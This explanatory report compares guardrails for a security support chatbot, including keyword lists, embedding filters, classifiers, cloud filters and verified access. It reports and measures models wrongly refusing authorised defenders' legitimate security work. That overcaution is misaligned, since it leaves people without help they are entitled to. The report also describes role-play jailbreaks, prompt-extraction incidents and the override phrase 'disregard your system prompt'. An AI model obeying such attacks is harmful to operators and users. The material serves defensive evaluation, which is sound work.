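The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

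One kind of filter uses embedding similarity to define what the bot is for instead of what it forbids. The operator collects questions the bot should answer, averages their embeddings, and refuses any request whose similarity to that average is below a threshold. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and two legitimate questions were at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4). With a threshold of 0.7, a request at (0.8, 0.6) passes because its similarity to the average is 0.98, while a request at (0, 1) fails because its similarity is 0.45.

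A variant compares the request with the company's documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that looks up passages for each query and refuses the query if its average similarity to them is below 0.3. This blocks off-topic requests, but it can also block a sensible question if the search finds poor passages.

A similarity threshold that suits one field may be useless in another. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a language model for security work, describes a check for overlap between training texts and test questions. Security texts tended to be similar by default, partly because they share so much terminology, so the developers raised their threshold to 0.8. The support bot would have the same difficulty because legitimate and harmful requests would have similarly high scores.

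Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, measured both kinds of error for off-topic requests on 17,201 model-written prompts, about half of them off-topic. Comparing each prompt with the operator's standing instructions by cosine similarity gave a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.42. Comparing it with three on-topic and three off-topic examples gave 0.94 and 0.63. Given the even split, these figures imply that the first method wrongly refused about 1% of legitimate prompts and the second about 4%. At the support bot, that would be roughly 130 and 400 customers a day. Both are far below 1,996, although real customers write less tidily than the model did.

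### The export control assistant

Rzepka and colleagues at Hokkaido University tested whether people could get past such a filter by using specialist vocabulary. They wanted to stop outsiders from using the paid model behind their export control chatbot for other purposes. An expert who handles researchers' enquiries had written 86 suitable questions, such as "What kind of satellites are regulated?"

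They built two filters. One was the averaging filter described above, with the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. The other was a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, in this case the same two sets of 86. They ran both filters with five embedding models.

Rzepka and colleagues tested the filters on off-topic questions from two Japanese safety collections, 34 from one and 336 from the other. They put one to five random terms from a trade body's list of 6,582 in front of each question. The table shows the share of the 336 questions that each filter correctly refused.

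| Embedding model | Averaging, 1 term | Averaging, 5 terms | Boundary, 1 term | Boundary, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| Multilingual E5 | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| BGE-M3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| BGE Gemma 2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that averaging resists padding much better than the boundary method. On the 336 requests, their figures support this only for Gemma 2, the strongest embedding model. With the other four models, the boundary method refused more requests at every level of padding. On the smaller collection, averaging also did better with Japanese BERT when four or five terms were added. Gemma 2 took about ten times as long to run as Sentence-BERT on their laptop. An operator who read the conclusion and chose averaging with a lighter model could end up with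 a filter that misses nine in ten requests padded with five trade terms.

They did not measure how many legitimate questions either filter refused. Every request in the test was off-topic, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%. They chose the threshold on a set in which half the questions were legitimate, which makes such an extreme result unlikely, but they report no accuracy for that set and kept no legitimate questions aside for testing.

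This gap matters most for the best result. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that, with Gemma 2, extra trade terms push a request away from the tight cluster of real questions. If so, the same might happen when an exporter pastes in a list of parts and asks which ones need a licence. Testing twenty such questions would have given a first indication.

The study also tests whether the filters recognise off-topic requests, not harmful ones. Some of the off-topic requests were dangerous, but the filters only had to recognise that they weren't about export controls. A question about how to ship a controlled laser without a licence is on topic, and nothing in the results suggests that either filter would refuse it. Most misuse of the support bot is also on topic, since the requests concern passwords, phishing and keyloggers. A similarity filter there would be more useful for blocking unrelated requests,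 such as homework questions, than for blocking this misuse.

The operator could instead store examples of misuse and block any request close to one of them. That should catch many synonyms the list misses. But small changes of wording can reverse a request's purpose while barely changing its embedding. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a program that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. The program missed all 56 changes of meaning in his tests. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

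His test sets were small, and the program compared pairs of instructions, not requests from users. The results also depended on the embedding model. When a faithful rewording and a reversal shared about as many words with the original, the best two of nine set-ups ranked the rewording higher 79 to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, "How do I find a keylogger on my laptop?" and "How do I hide a keylogger on my laptop?" differ by one word, and a threshold loose enough to catch rewordings of the second would probably block the first.

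## Classifiers and model refusals that judge the whole request

A request to find a keylogger and a request to hide one have similar embeddings, but a program called a *classifier* can learn to tell them apart if it has enough labelled examples of both. The classifier scores the whole request, and the filter blocks the request if the score is above a set *threshold*.

### From labelled requests to a threshold

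To build a classifier, developers usually take a language model already trained on ordinary text and train it further on thousands of requests that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. For each request, the program calculates a score between 0 and 1, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to move the score towards the label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. After many rounds, "hide" next to "keylogger" should raise the score and "find" next to it should lower it. Graham's spam filter worked similarly but gave each word one fixed weight, whereas a word's effect in this kind of classifier can depend on the surrounding words and their order.

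Developers can generate some of the training examples instead of collecting them all. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers generated examples of permitted and restricted content from a written set of rules. To cover dangerous chemistry, they wrote different rules and trained classifiers on examples generated from those.

Using exact matching to label test texts can make a detector's results misleading. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tested detectors for prompt injection, at first labelled a text as an attack if it contained the attack's exact wording. The test software had broken the longer attacks across lines and changed some characters, so the comparison failed and every text with one type of attack was labelled "benign". A detector that correctly flagged those texts would have appeared to block them wrongly.

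To choose a threshold, the operator scores legitimate requests that were not used in training and decides how many wrong blocks to accept. If the limit is 1% and there are 300 requests, the three with the highest scores determine the threshold, so a few odd requests can move it a long way. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a handful of harmless texts with high scores made the 1% threshold unstable for a detector based on Meta's Llama model.

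The next table puts assumed figures on the choice for the support bot.

| Threshold | Misuse caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 of 20 | 499 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 17 of 20 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 12 of 20 | 10 | 55% |

Moving the threshold trades misses for wrong blocks, but doesn't make the classifier better at telling requests apart. A word list doesn't give the operator this control, because a request either contains a listed word or doesn't. On these figures, the highest threshold, 0.9, catches the same 12 misuse requests as the ten-word list, with 10 wrong blocks instead of 1,996. The operator would have to measure whether real classifiers come close to this on a security company's traffic.

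### Judging a request against a written policy

An operator can also give a language model a written policy along with the request and ask whether the request breaks the policy. The support bot's policy might forbid answers that help someone get into another person's device or account. "How do I hide a keylogger on my wife's laptop?" shares almost no words with that policy but clearly breaks it. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy and repeating the tests, without retraining the model.

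Some products combine this approach with training. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (2025) describes a filter that runs in front of a customer's model and uses Llama Guard 3, a language model fine-tuned to classify content. It labels each request safe or unsafe and names one of 13 standard categories. The operator chooses which categories to log and which to block. Cloudflare considered keyword lists useful for precise subjects but too easy to get past and unable to take context into account. However, Cloudflare sells this filter, and its announcement doesn't report the filter's recall or how often it blocks legitimate requests.

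Running a second model on every request takes time. Cloudflare stops waiting after two seconds and relies on whichever checks have finished, so a request could go through without a verdict from Llama Guard. Its logs record the verdict but not the text of the request, so an operator who wants to read every wrongly blocked request would have to store requests elsewhere.

### Refusals that come from the model

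A model can refuse a request that has passed every filter. Its developer trains it on examples and people's ratings of its answers so that it tends to decline certain requests. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes this training from filters, which operators can change without changing the model.

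An operator can control a classifier more directly than a model's refusals. A classifier produces a score that the application can log and compare with a threshold. A refusal arrives as ordinary text, produced by the same model parameters as every other answer, so the support bot's operator has no threshold to raise. The operator can still adjust the standing instructions and see whether the model refuses less.

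Unit 42 tested model refusals and answer filters on the same 123 harmful prompts. With the filters on requests switched off, the model refused 109 of them. Filters on the answers stopped another 8 to 13, depending on the platform.

### Three cloud filters on the same prompts

Unit 42 compared the filters on three large cloud platforms, which it did not name, before 10 March 2025. It set every filter to its strictest level and tested them with 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 harmful jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards). The jailbreaks came from a public collection, and each had already worked on a model at least once.

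The first two columns of figures below show the results for filters on requests. The other columns apply those rates to the support bot's daily traffic and include its assumed word list for comparison.

| Filter | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Misuse caught at the bot | Wrong blocks at the bot | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 11 | 10 | 51% |
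| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 18 | 60 | 23% |
| Platform 3 | 93% | 13.1% | 19 | 1,307 | 1.4% |
| Ten-word list | 60% | 20% | 12 | 1,996 | 0.6% |

Platform 2 looks far better than the blocklist. It catches 50% more misuse requests and wrongly blocks only about 3% as many legitimate ones. Platform 3 catches one more misuse request than Platform 2 but wrongly blocks more than 1,200 additional legitimate requests, so buying a classifier doesn't by itself solve the problem.

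The figures for the bot are almost certainly too favourable. Unit 42 took its harmless prompts from collections of photography descriptions, encyclopaedia questions, university mathematics and Python code, and added some sentences with words such as "kill", whereas a security company's customers routinely write about attacks. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. For Platform 1, Unit 42 lists 65 harmful prompts blocked and 51 missed, which adds up to 116, not 123.

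Platform 1 blocked one harmless prompt and Platform 2 blocked six, all of them requests to review code. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were code reviews. If each of the four collections supplied a quarter of the prompts, Platform 2 blocked 2.4% of the code reviews, four times its overall rate, and Platform 3 blocked 10% of the code reviews and 38% of the mathematics questions. Unit 42 suspects that keywords or formats common in code set off the filters, but it didn't test this by changing the prompts, and alarming words are unlikely to explain the blocked mathematics questions. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems and so has some interest in finding faults in the platforms' own filters.

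Wording still helped people get past these filters. Of the 71 harmful prompts that Unit 42 lists as missed on the three platforms, 59 used role play, such as asking the model to answer as a character in a story. These prompts changed the apparent purpose of the request, which a classifier has to judge, and none needed a synonym missing from a blocklist.

### Wrong blocks on ordinary traffic

Anthropic has published much lower rates from its own traffic. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised the refusal rate by 0.38%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), ran on real traffic in detect-only mode (which its developers call a "shadow deployment") from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it added 3.5% to the computation required.

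The system uses little compute because most requests are checked only by a *probe*, a small classifier that works on the numbers the main model computes while it processes a text. The probe scored every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a closer check. In attack tests, nobody found a single method that got all eight forbidden questions answered even half as fully as a model without safeguards would answer them.

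At the support bot, a 0.05% refusal rate would mean five refused requests a day. That rate includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals must be lower. But any overall rate can be low even when specialists are blocked often. If one user in a thousand worked in a field where the classifiers blocked 20% of questions, those users would add only 0.02 percentage points to the average.

### Trigger words in injection detectors

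The harmless sentences in NotInject, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, show how much prompt injection detectors depend on trigger words. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) points out that a detector can score well on attacks and everyday text and still block many realistic requests.

Current detectors vary widely in how often they flag harmless sentences that contain trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the guard models LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the 339 sentences. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 4 of the 113 with three, while WildGuard flagged 1 with one trigger word and 3 with three. Trigger words evidently don't have to cause wrong blocks, but these scores mean little without the share of real attacks each model catches.

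Trying to catch more attacks can undo progress in reducing wrong blocks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adding one detection method raised a system's wrong blocks on NotInject from 3 to 13. Other detectors flag so much harmless text that they are unusable. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that two public detectors flagged every harmless passage they received from README files, which explain how to install and use a program. One also flagged two of five plain sentences, including a remark about nice weather.

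*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows how a classifier learns this behaviour. One of the three detectors built for the study adds up a weight for each word in a message, so its weights can be read directly. Apart from very common words, those with the largest weights towards "attack" included "system", "internal", "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". The detector assigned an attack probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that would make a legal research tool resist attacks, and 0.72 to a request to explain the danger of the phrase "disregard your system prompt".

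This program learned to block those words because they appeared more often in attacks than in harmless texts in its training data. The other two detectors in *PIDS-Bench* also blocked harmless requests of this kind, but they combine words in ways that nobody can read from a list of weights, so it is unclear whether their errors have the same cause.

### Scale AI's study of student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* is the most direct test of whether models trained to refuse requests treat security specialists the way a word list would. David Campbell, Neil Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published it in March 2026. They collected 2,390 single requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from people authorized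 to do the work.

The students used three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%, or 291 refusals. The researchers then searched the requests for eleven words:

- *exploit*, *payload*, *shell*, *bypass*, *crack* and *brute*
- *dump*, *pivot*, *c2*, *obfuscate* and *evasion*

The analysis matched whole words and removed "PowerShell" before looking for "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests with at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

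The refusal rate also depended on the task. It was 43.8% for hardening a system (changing its settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to an incident. The models refused no requests about analysing logs.

#### Two groups that may differ in more than words

The researchers compared requests with and without attack words as they occurred in the competition. They did not write each request in two versions or assign the words at random, so the two groups may not be semantically equivalent, though the abstract describes them that way. A student who writes "payload" may also be asking for something more dangerous, which the models would refuse more often whatever the wording. In an appendix, the researchers promise causal evidence from removing attack terms, but the instructions and worked example there concern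 only statements of authorisation.

The split by vocabulary is also rough. The eleven words do not include "malware", "ransomware" or "password", so a request about malware could count as neutral, and the comparison may understate the effect of alarming words in general. The hardening requests are evidence against a larger effect, since the researchers identified them by words such as "harden" and "baseline", which sound purely defensive.

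The researchers also counted refusals by searching replies for a list of phrases, a method that had already miscounted GPT-4's replies to XSTest. One of the phrases, "could be used for", can easily occur in a helpful explanation. In a check of 200 replies, phrase matching flagged 100 as refusals and people flagged 70. The two agreed on 160 replies, so phrase matching must have wrongly counted 35 as refusals and missed 5 real ones. Helpful replies about attack tools probably contain such phrases more often than replies about firewalls, so the counting method may have produced part of the gap between 30.5% and 11.2%.

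#### What the AUC can and cannot show

To find out what triggered the refusals, the researchers trained programs to predict them from different kinds of information. They scored each program by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information given to the program | AUC |
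|---|---|
| Embedding of the request | 0.827 |
| All the researchers' labels | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and statements of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a request's closeness in meaning to harmful content and not to keywords. The published rates suggest a duller explanation for the low 0.572. If *p* is the share of requests with an attack word, then

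30.5% × *p* + 11.2% × (1 − *p*) = 12.2%

so *p* is about 5%. That is roughly 120 requests, of which the models refused about 36. The other 255 or so refusals, seven out of eight, were of requests without any of the eleven words. No program could have predicted those from words that weren't there.

For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC follows from two shares:

AUC = (1 + share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with the feature) ÷ 2

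For attack words alone, those shares are about 12% and 4%, which gives an AUC of 0.54. Rare words produce a low AUC even when their effect is strong. If the models had refused every request with an attack word and still refused 11.2% of the others, the AUC would be only about 0.66.

The embeddings' score of 0.827 doesn't rule out vocabulary as the cause either, because an embedding reflects a text's words as well as its meaning. It also contains hundreds of numbers, while the competing program had only the two kinds of label. The researchers also found that 32.7% of a refused request's ten nearest neighbours were refused too, compared with 12.3% for an answered request. Certain kinds of request are clearly refused more often, but it would take rewritten pairs to determine whether their shared words or their shared subject matter is responsible.

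#### Stating authorisation

Students who mentioned their permission or role, for instance by writing that they were on the blue team (the defenders), were refused more often (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Among requests that contained an attack word, the refusal rate was 50.0% with a mention of authorisation, the highest in the study, and 28.7% without one. These rates average out to the overall 30.5% only if about ten of the roughly 120 requests mentioned authorisation, so the 50.0% figure is weak evidence, based on about five refusals.

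The researchers also tested the effect of authorisation in an experiment. A language model rewrote the requests to remove the statement of authorisation, and refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison of groups, but the rewriting also changed other things. In their example, a student wants a program that tries default passwords on every web application "to train our cyber athletes", and in the new version, the student says only that this would improve the team's skills. Models can also refuse a request once and answer it on a second attempt, and the study reports no control that resubmitted the original wording.

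The competition's requests show that these models often failed people with a legitimate job to do, but not how many of those failures the words in the requests caused. The models are from 2024, so the results can't be used to estimate the failure rate in 2026.

### Training on pairs that differ in purpose

If a model already refuses safe questions because of their subject, training it on more examples of refusal can make it refuse more of them. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals raised the share of manipulative requests it refused from 9% to 85%, but it also raised refusals of the safe questions in XSTest, which have nothing to do with elections, from 2% to 74%.

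They then added pairs of requests on the same topic, one manipulative and one harmless. On 1,539 new pairs, the training had these effects:

| | Without pairs in the training | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 21 |

Before the change, a refusal was about as weak a sign of harm as a hit on the support bot's list, where the ratio was 3. Afterwards it was seven times as strong, but recall fell by four percentage points. López-Ávila and colleagues used the same procedure to write the training and test pairs, although from separate sources, and another model judged the replies. The result shows that a model can learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones within a topic, but not how well it would do on requests from real people or on cybersecurity.

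Models can also still react to individual words after training. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train models to resist prompt injection. Models trained with StruQ refused 70 to 71% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass", including a manual's instruction for ignoring whitespace when comparing two files. Models trained with SecAlign refused only 3 to 7% of general texts, but 45 to 65% of security texts containing the same words.

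SecAlign's training included harmless security documents labelled "safe". *The Autonomy Tax* reports that the models learned to react when a security subject and a trigger word appeared together, so security staff would notice a problem that most readers would hardly notice. The support bot's operator should test pairs on security subjects even if a supplier reports excellent results on general ones.

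### The safety margin on cyber requests

Anthropic has explained why its classifiers block some harmless security questions. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose a low threshold, in the terms of the support bot's table, blocking requests it knew were probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the safety margin and says it was much larger than for any earlier model.

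It sorts security requests into four groups, which Anthropic sets out in a later post:

| Group | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | writing malware, phishing that delivers malware | block |
| High-risk dual use | authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | let many through, but block a large fraction |
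| Benign | log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | let through, apart from errors |

This scheme sorts requests by what the answer lets someone do. A customer who asks what to do after a colleague opened a phishing e-mail, or who pastes in a log, falls in the benign group. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, so an operator who wants to stop people from using the support bot for fraudulent e-mails needs to check what else covers them.

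According to The Hacker News (2026), Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's harmful single-message cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. After Amazon's researchers found a way around the classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that it says blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

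To blocked users, this can look just like a blocklist. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that the safeguards seemed "keyword based" and that asking for secure code was enough to trigger them. it-daily relays developers' reports that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or project file caused blocks. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a block on an earlier Claude model when he asked about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes.

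These are anecdotes, and a user can't tell from a few blocks whether a word list or an over-cautious classifier caused them. Sending a harmless and a harmful request that contain the same word would be more informative. The complaint about project files does fit *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which reports that the classifiers for the successor, Claude Opus 5, check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and that any of it can cause a block. A customer with a 300-line log may therefore have the same trouble with a classifier as with the list.

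Published error rates are scarce. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an Anthropic figure that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but this figure covers all subjects and includes justified interventions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of the effect within a sensitive field, reporting that Fable 5's score on an independent test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. Because these were exam questions, nearly all the refusals were presumably mistakes.

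Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. It allows Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access, and SecurityWeek reports that at launch the company expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. That figure is a forecast, and fewer interventions could also mean that more harmful requests get through.

### Verified access for defenders

A classifier can't determine from the text whether a request to break into a server comes from the server's owner, and in the Scale AI study, honest claims of permission seem to have made refusals more likely. Anthropic and OpenAI now vet users separately and relax the safeguards for those who pass.

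OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. On the programme's page, it warns that automated monitors may affect developers and security professionals on ordinary accounts while it adjusts its classifiers. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. They could also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Here OpenAI changed the model's own refusals as well as the filters around it. In May, it introduced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

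Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and similar work, and is open to individuals who show an identity document. Red Team Access, for authorised break-in tests, is only for organisations, which must also supply evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though Red Team Access decisions were taking longer.

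Anthropic tells approved members to expect some refusals and classifier blocks even on work that their access level allows. The approval checks can also exclude students and small firms that do legitimate work but lack the paperwork. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most capable tools.

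The support bot's operator could join Anthropic's programme for its own security team but not for its customers. By default, approval covers work on the member's own systems. A company can apply separately to serve customers if its staff review every result or if customers cannot direct the model. Anthropic lists approval as not yet available for products in which customers write the prompts, such as the support bot.

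## Deciding what a word list should do in a working system

The support bot's customers can't get verified access through Anthropic's programme, so the operator has to decide for itself what the filter should stop. The ten-word list is a poor filter, but the same matching software can do other jobs well, and a match doesn't have to block the request.

### When the string itself must not pass

A word list is suited to blocking a particular string, whatever the surrounding text means. To test an entry, the operator can take a message that contains it and reword the message without it. If the operator would still want to block the reworded message, a list is the wrong tool.

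| What the operator wants to stop | What remains after rewording | Does a list suit the job? |
|---|---|---|
| A secret access key | Nothing that opens an account | Yes, as a pattern |
| A marker string planted in a confidential text | No proof that the text has leaked | Yes, on responses |
| The codename of an unreleased product | Perhaps a hint that a product is coming | Mostly |
| A name that a court has ordered the company not to print | Perhaps enough to identify the person | Partly |
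| Investment advice | The same advice | No |
| Help with breaking into an account | The same help | No |

A marker string is a random sequence, such as "larch-40418-quill", that the operator puts in a confidential text like the bot's standing instructions. No customer will type it by chance, so if it appears in a response, the model has almost certainly copied from that text. Searching for the marker won't catch leaks in which the model paraphrases the text.

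Unusual codenames work better as blocklist entries. LiteLLM uses "project_apollo" as an example entry. Listing only "Apollo" would block employees' questions about the moon landings. A company that lists "project_apollo" should check that the filter also matches the name written with a space.

A court order may force the operator to block a name. The block also affects other people with that name, as it did when ChatGPT refused to print names such as David Mayer. If the operator applies the block only to responses, users can at least mention a friend with that name in their requests.

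Even for keys, a list mainly prevents accidents. If an employee pastes in a settings file without noticing that it contains a key, the list will catch it, but a thief can get past the list by splitting the key in two or encoding it.

Topics and intentions are poor targets for a word list because people can express them in different words. LiteLLM nevertheless includes keyword categories for legal advice, gender stereotypes and coaching on fraudulent insurance claims. Its documentation warns that rules can flag legitimate discussions of bias, and suggests combining them with trained models where accuracy is critical.

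### Lists on responses

A blocklist applied to responses checks what the model wrote, so rewording the question isn't enough to get a codename past it, but a user can still ask the model to spell the name backwards. The ten security words would work even worse on responses than on requests, because the bot can hardly explain how to reset a password without writing "password".

If a customer pastes in a log that contains an access key, masking the key is better than blocking the message, because the model can still explain the fault. But during a trial of the masking rule, LiteLLM's logging-only mode doesn't mask keys in the text it logs. The operator should remove them before storing that text, or the trial will create a new set of stored keys.

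### Short-lived entries during an incident

Website operators have long used temporary blocking rules called *virtual patches*. The *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, defines a virtual patch as a layer that blocks attempts to exploit a known flaw without changing the faulty code. The patch helps only against attacks its rules recognise, so programmers still have to fix the flaw.

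If somebody publishes a prompt that makes a support bot reveal its standing instructions, and hundreds of people paste it in unchanged, blocking a distinctive phrase from that prompt would stop most of the copies and affect very few customers. OWASP warns against rules that match only the exact text of one attack because they soon lose their value. That is acceptable here because the rule only has to work until the operator changes the instructions or removes any confidential information from them.

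In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C is sceptical of blocklists because attackers can always rephrase. This is a good reason not to rely on a blocklist entry to stop people who write their own version of a prompt, but most people who copy a prompt won't reword it, so the entry can still block them.

OWASP recommends agreeing on a fast approval process and the conditions for switching a rule off before an incident happens. It also recommends running each new rule in log-only mode first. In an emergency, the operator can shorten this trial by testing the phrase against last week's messages, which takes minutes.

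### Block, record or send on

A match on a secret key is reason enough for the operator to act. An operator learns so little about a request from a match on "payload" that they might only record the match or send the request to a classifier.

Recording hits doesn't stop misuse, though it also doesn't harm customers. Only one in every 167 hits at the bot is a misuse request, so recording is more useful for counting than for catching anyone.

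In a *cascade*, a check that takes little compute decides which requests go to a slower, better one. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the misuse it sees and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate requests. If it checks only the word list's hits, it catches 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 misuse requests a day and wrongly blocks 1,996 × 0.02, or about 40, legitimate ones.

| Arrangement | Misuse stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Requests the classifier checks |
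|---|---|---|---|
| Block every hit | 12 of 20 | 1,996 | 0 |
| Record every hit | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier on hits only | 10.8 of 20 | 40 | 2,008 |
| Classifier on everything | 18 of 20 | 200 | 10,000 |

The cascade removes 98% of the list's wrong blocks and gives up about one catch a day. But the classifier never sees the 8 misuse requests without a listed word, so the list caps the cascade's recall at its own 60%, however good the classifier is:

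recall of the cascade = recall of the list × recall of the classifier on hits = 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%

If misusers learned to reword and only 2 of their 20 requests contained a listed word, the cascade would catch 1.8.

A longer list makes more sense when hits go to a classifier than when they are blocked outright. With the synonyms from the earlier example, the list would send 16 misuse requests and 2,994 legitimate ones to the classifier, which would catch 14.4 of the misuse requests and wrongly block about 60 of the legitimate ones. Adding the synonyms would therefore catch 3.6 more misuse requests and wrongly block about 20 more legitimate ones. When every hit led to a block, adding them caught four more misuse requests and wrongly blocked 998 more legitimate ones.

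The figure of 40 wrong blocks is probably too low, because legitimate requests with listed words are likely to be the hardest for the classifier. It could wrongly block 8% of those requests and 0.5% of other legitimate requests, and the average would still be 2%. If it checked everything, it would still wrongly block 200 requests, but 160 of them would be hits. Running it only on hits would then prevent just 40 wrong blocks and miss 7.2 misuse requests that it could have caught.

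Using the list as a first stage mainly saves computation, and at this size the saving is small. If each check cost a tenth of a cent, checking all 10,000 requests would cost about $8 a day more than checking only those the list flags. A service with a thousand times the traffic might reasonably want a first stage that takes little computation, but it would need one that misses very little. The probe in Anthropic's newer system is a better example of such a stage than a ten-word list.

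### A list of 550 words that flags without rejecting

*Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (Muhaimin and Mastorakis, 2025) describes a system from the University of Notre Dame in which a listed word leads to further analysis instead of a rejection. Muhaimin and Mastorakis took the words from ALERT, a collection of 14,500 harmful prompts. They removed common words and others typical of safe text, such as "house" and "dog", then used two statistical measures to find words that distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. The resulting 550 words include "bomb", "suicide", "revenge" and "shooting".

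The system also checks for encoded text, foreign languages and manipulative terms, and uses a general-purpose classifier. If it flags a prompt, it extracts relevant sentences from research papers on attacks and defences, summarises them, and gives the model the summary along with the prompt. The model then determines the response. Muhaimin and Mastorakis chose this design because users may trigger the filter innocently, and because questions about harmful topics can often have safe answers.

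They report that the system detected 98.71% of malicious prompts across five collections. This figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the words came from one of the five collections, ALERT. The detection rate was 99.73% on ALERT and 87.89% on the collection with the lowest rate. They also ran no explicit test for false positives, so a system that flagged every prompt would have scored 100%.

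About 90% of the test prompts came from a single collection, described as 205,000 harmful prompts. It appears to be the collection that Ayub and Majumdar (2024) put together in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, but they count only 109,934 malicious prompts among 467,057. The collection may have changed since, but if it hadn't, at least 95,000 of the 205,000 prompts were harmless, and a system that flagged 98.72% of the total must have flagged at least 97% of the harmless ones.

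A false positive also delays the answer. By Muhaimin and Mastorakis's own figures, a prompt took 6.98 seconds on average if the system judged it safe and 114.54 seconds if not, although they argue that a false positive only adds computation. At the support bot, 1,996 customers a day would wait almost two minutes for an answer. More could be affected, because the system treats strings of eight or more hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f) as possible encoded text. Security logs contain many such strings, since programs identify files by long hexadecimal codes.

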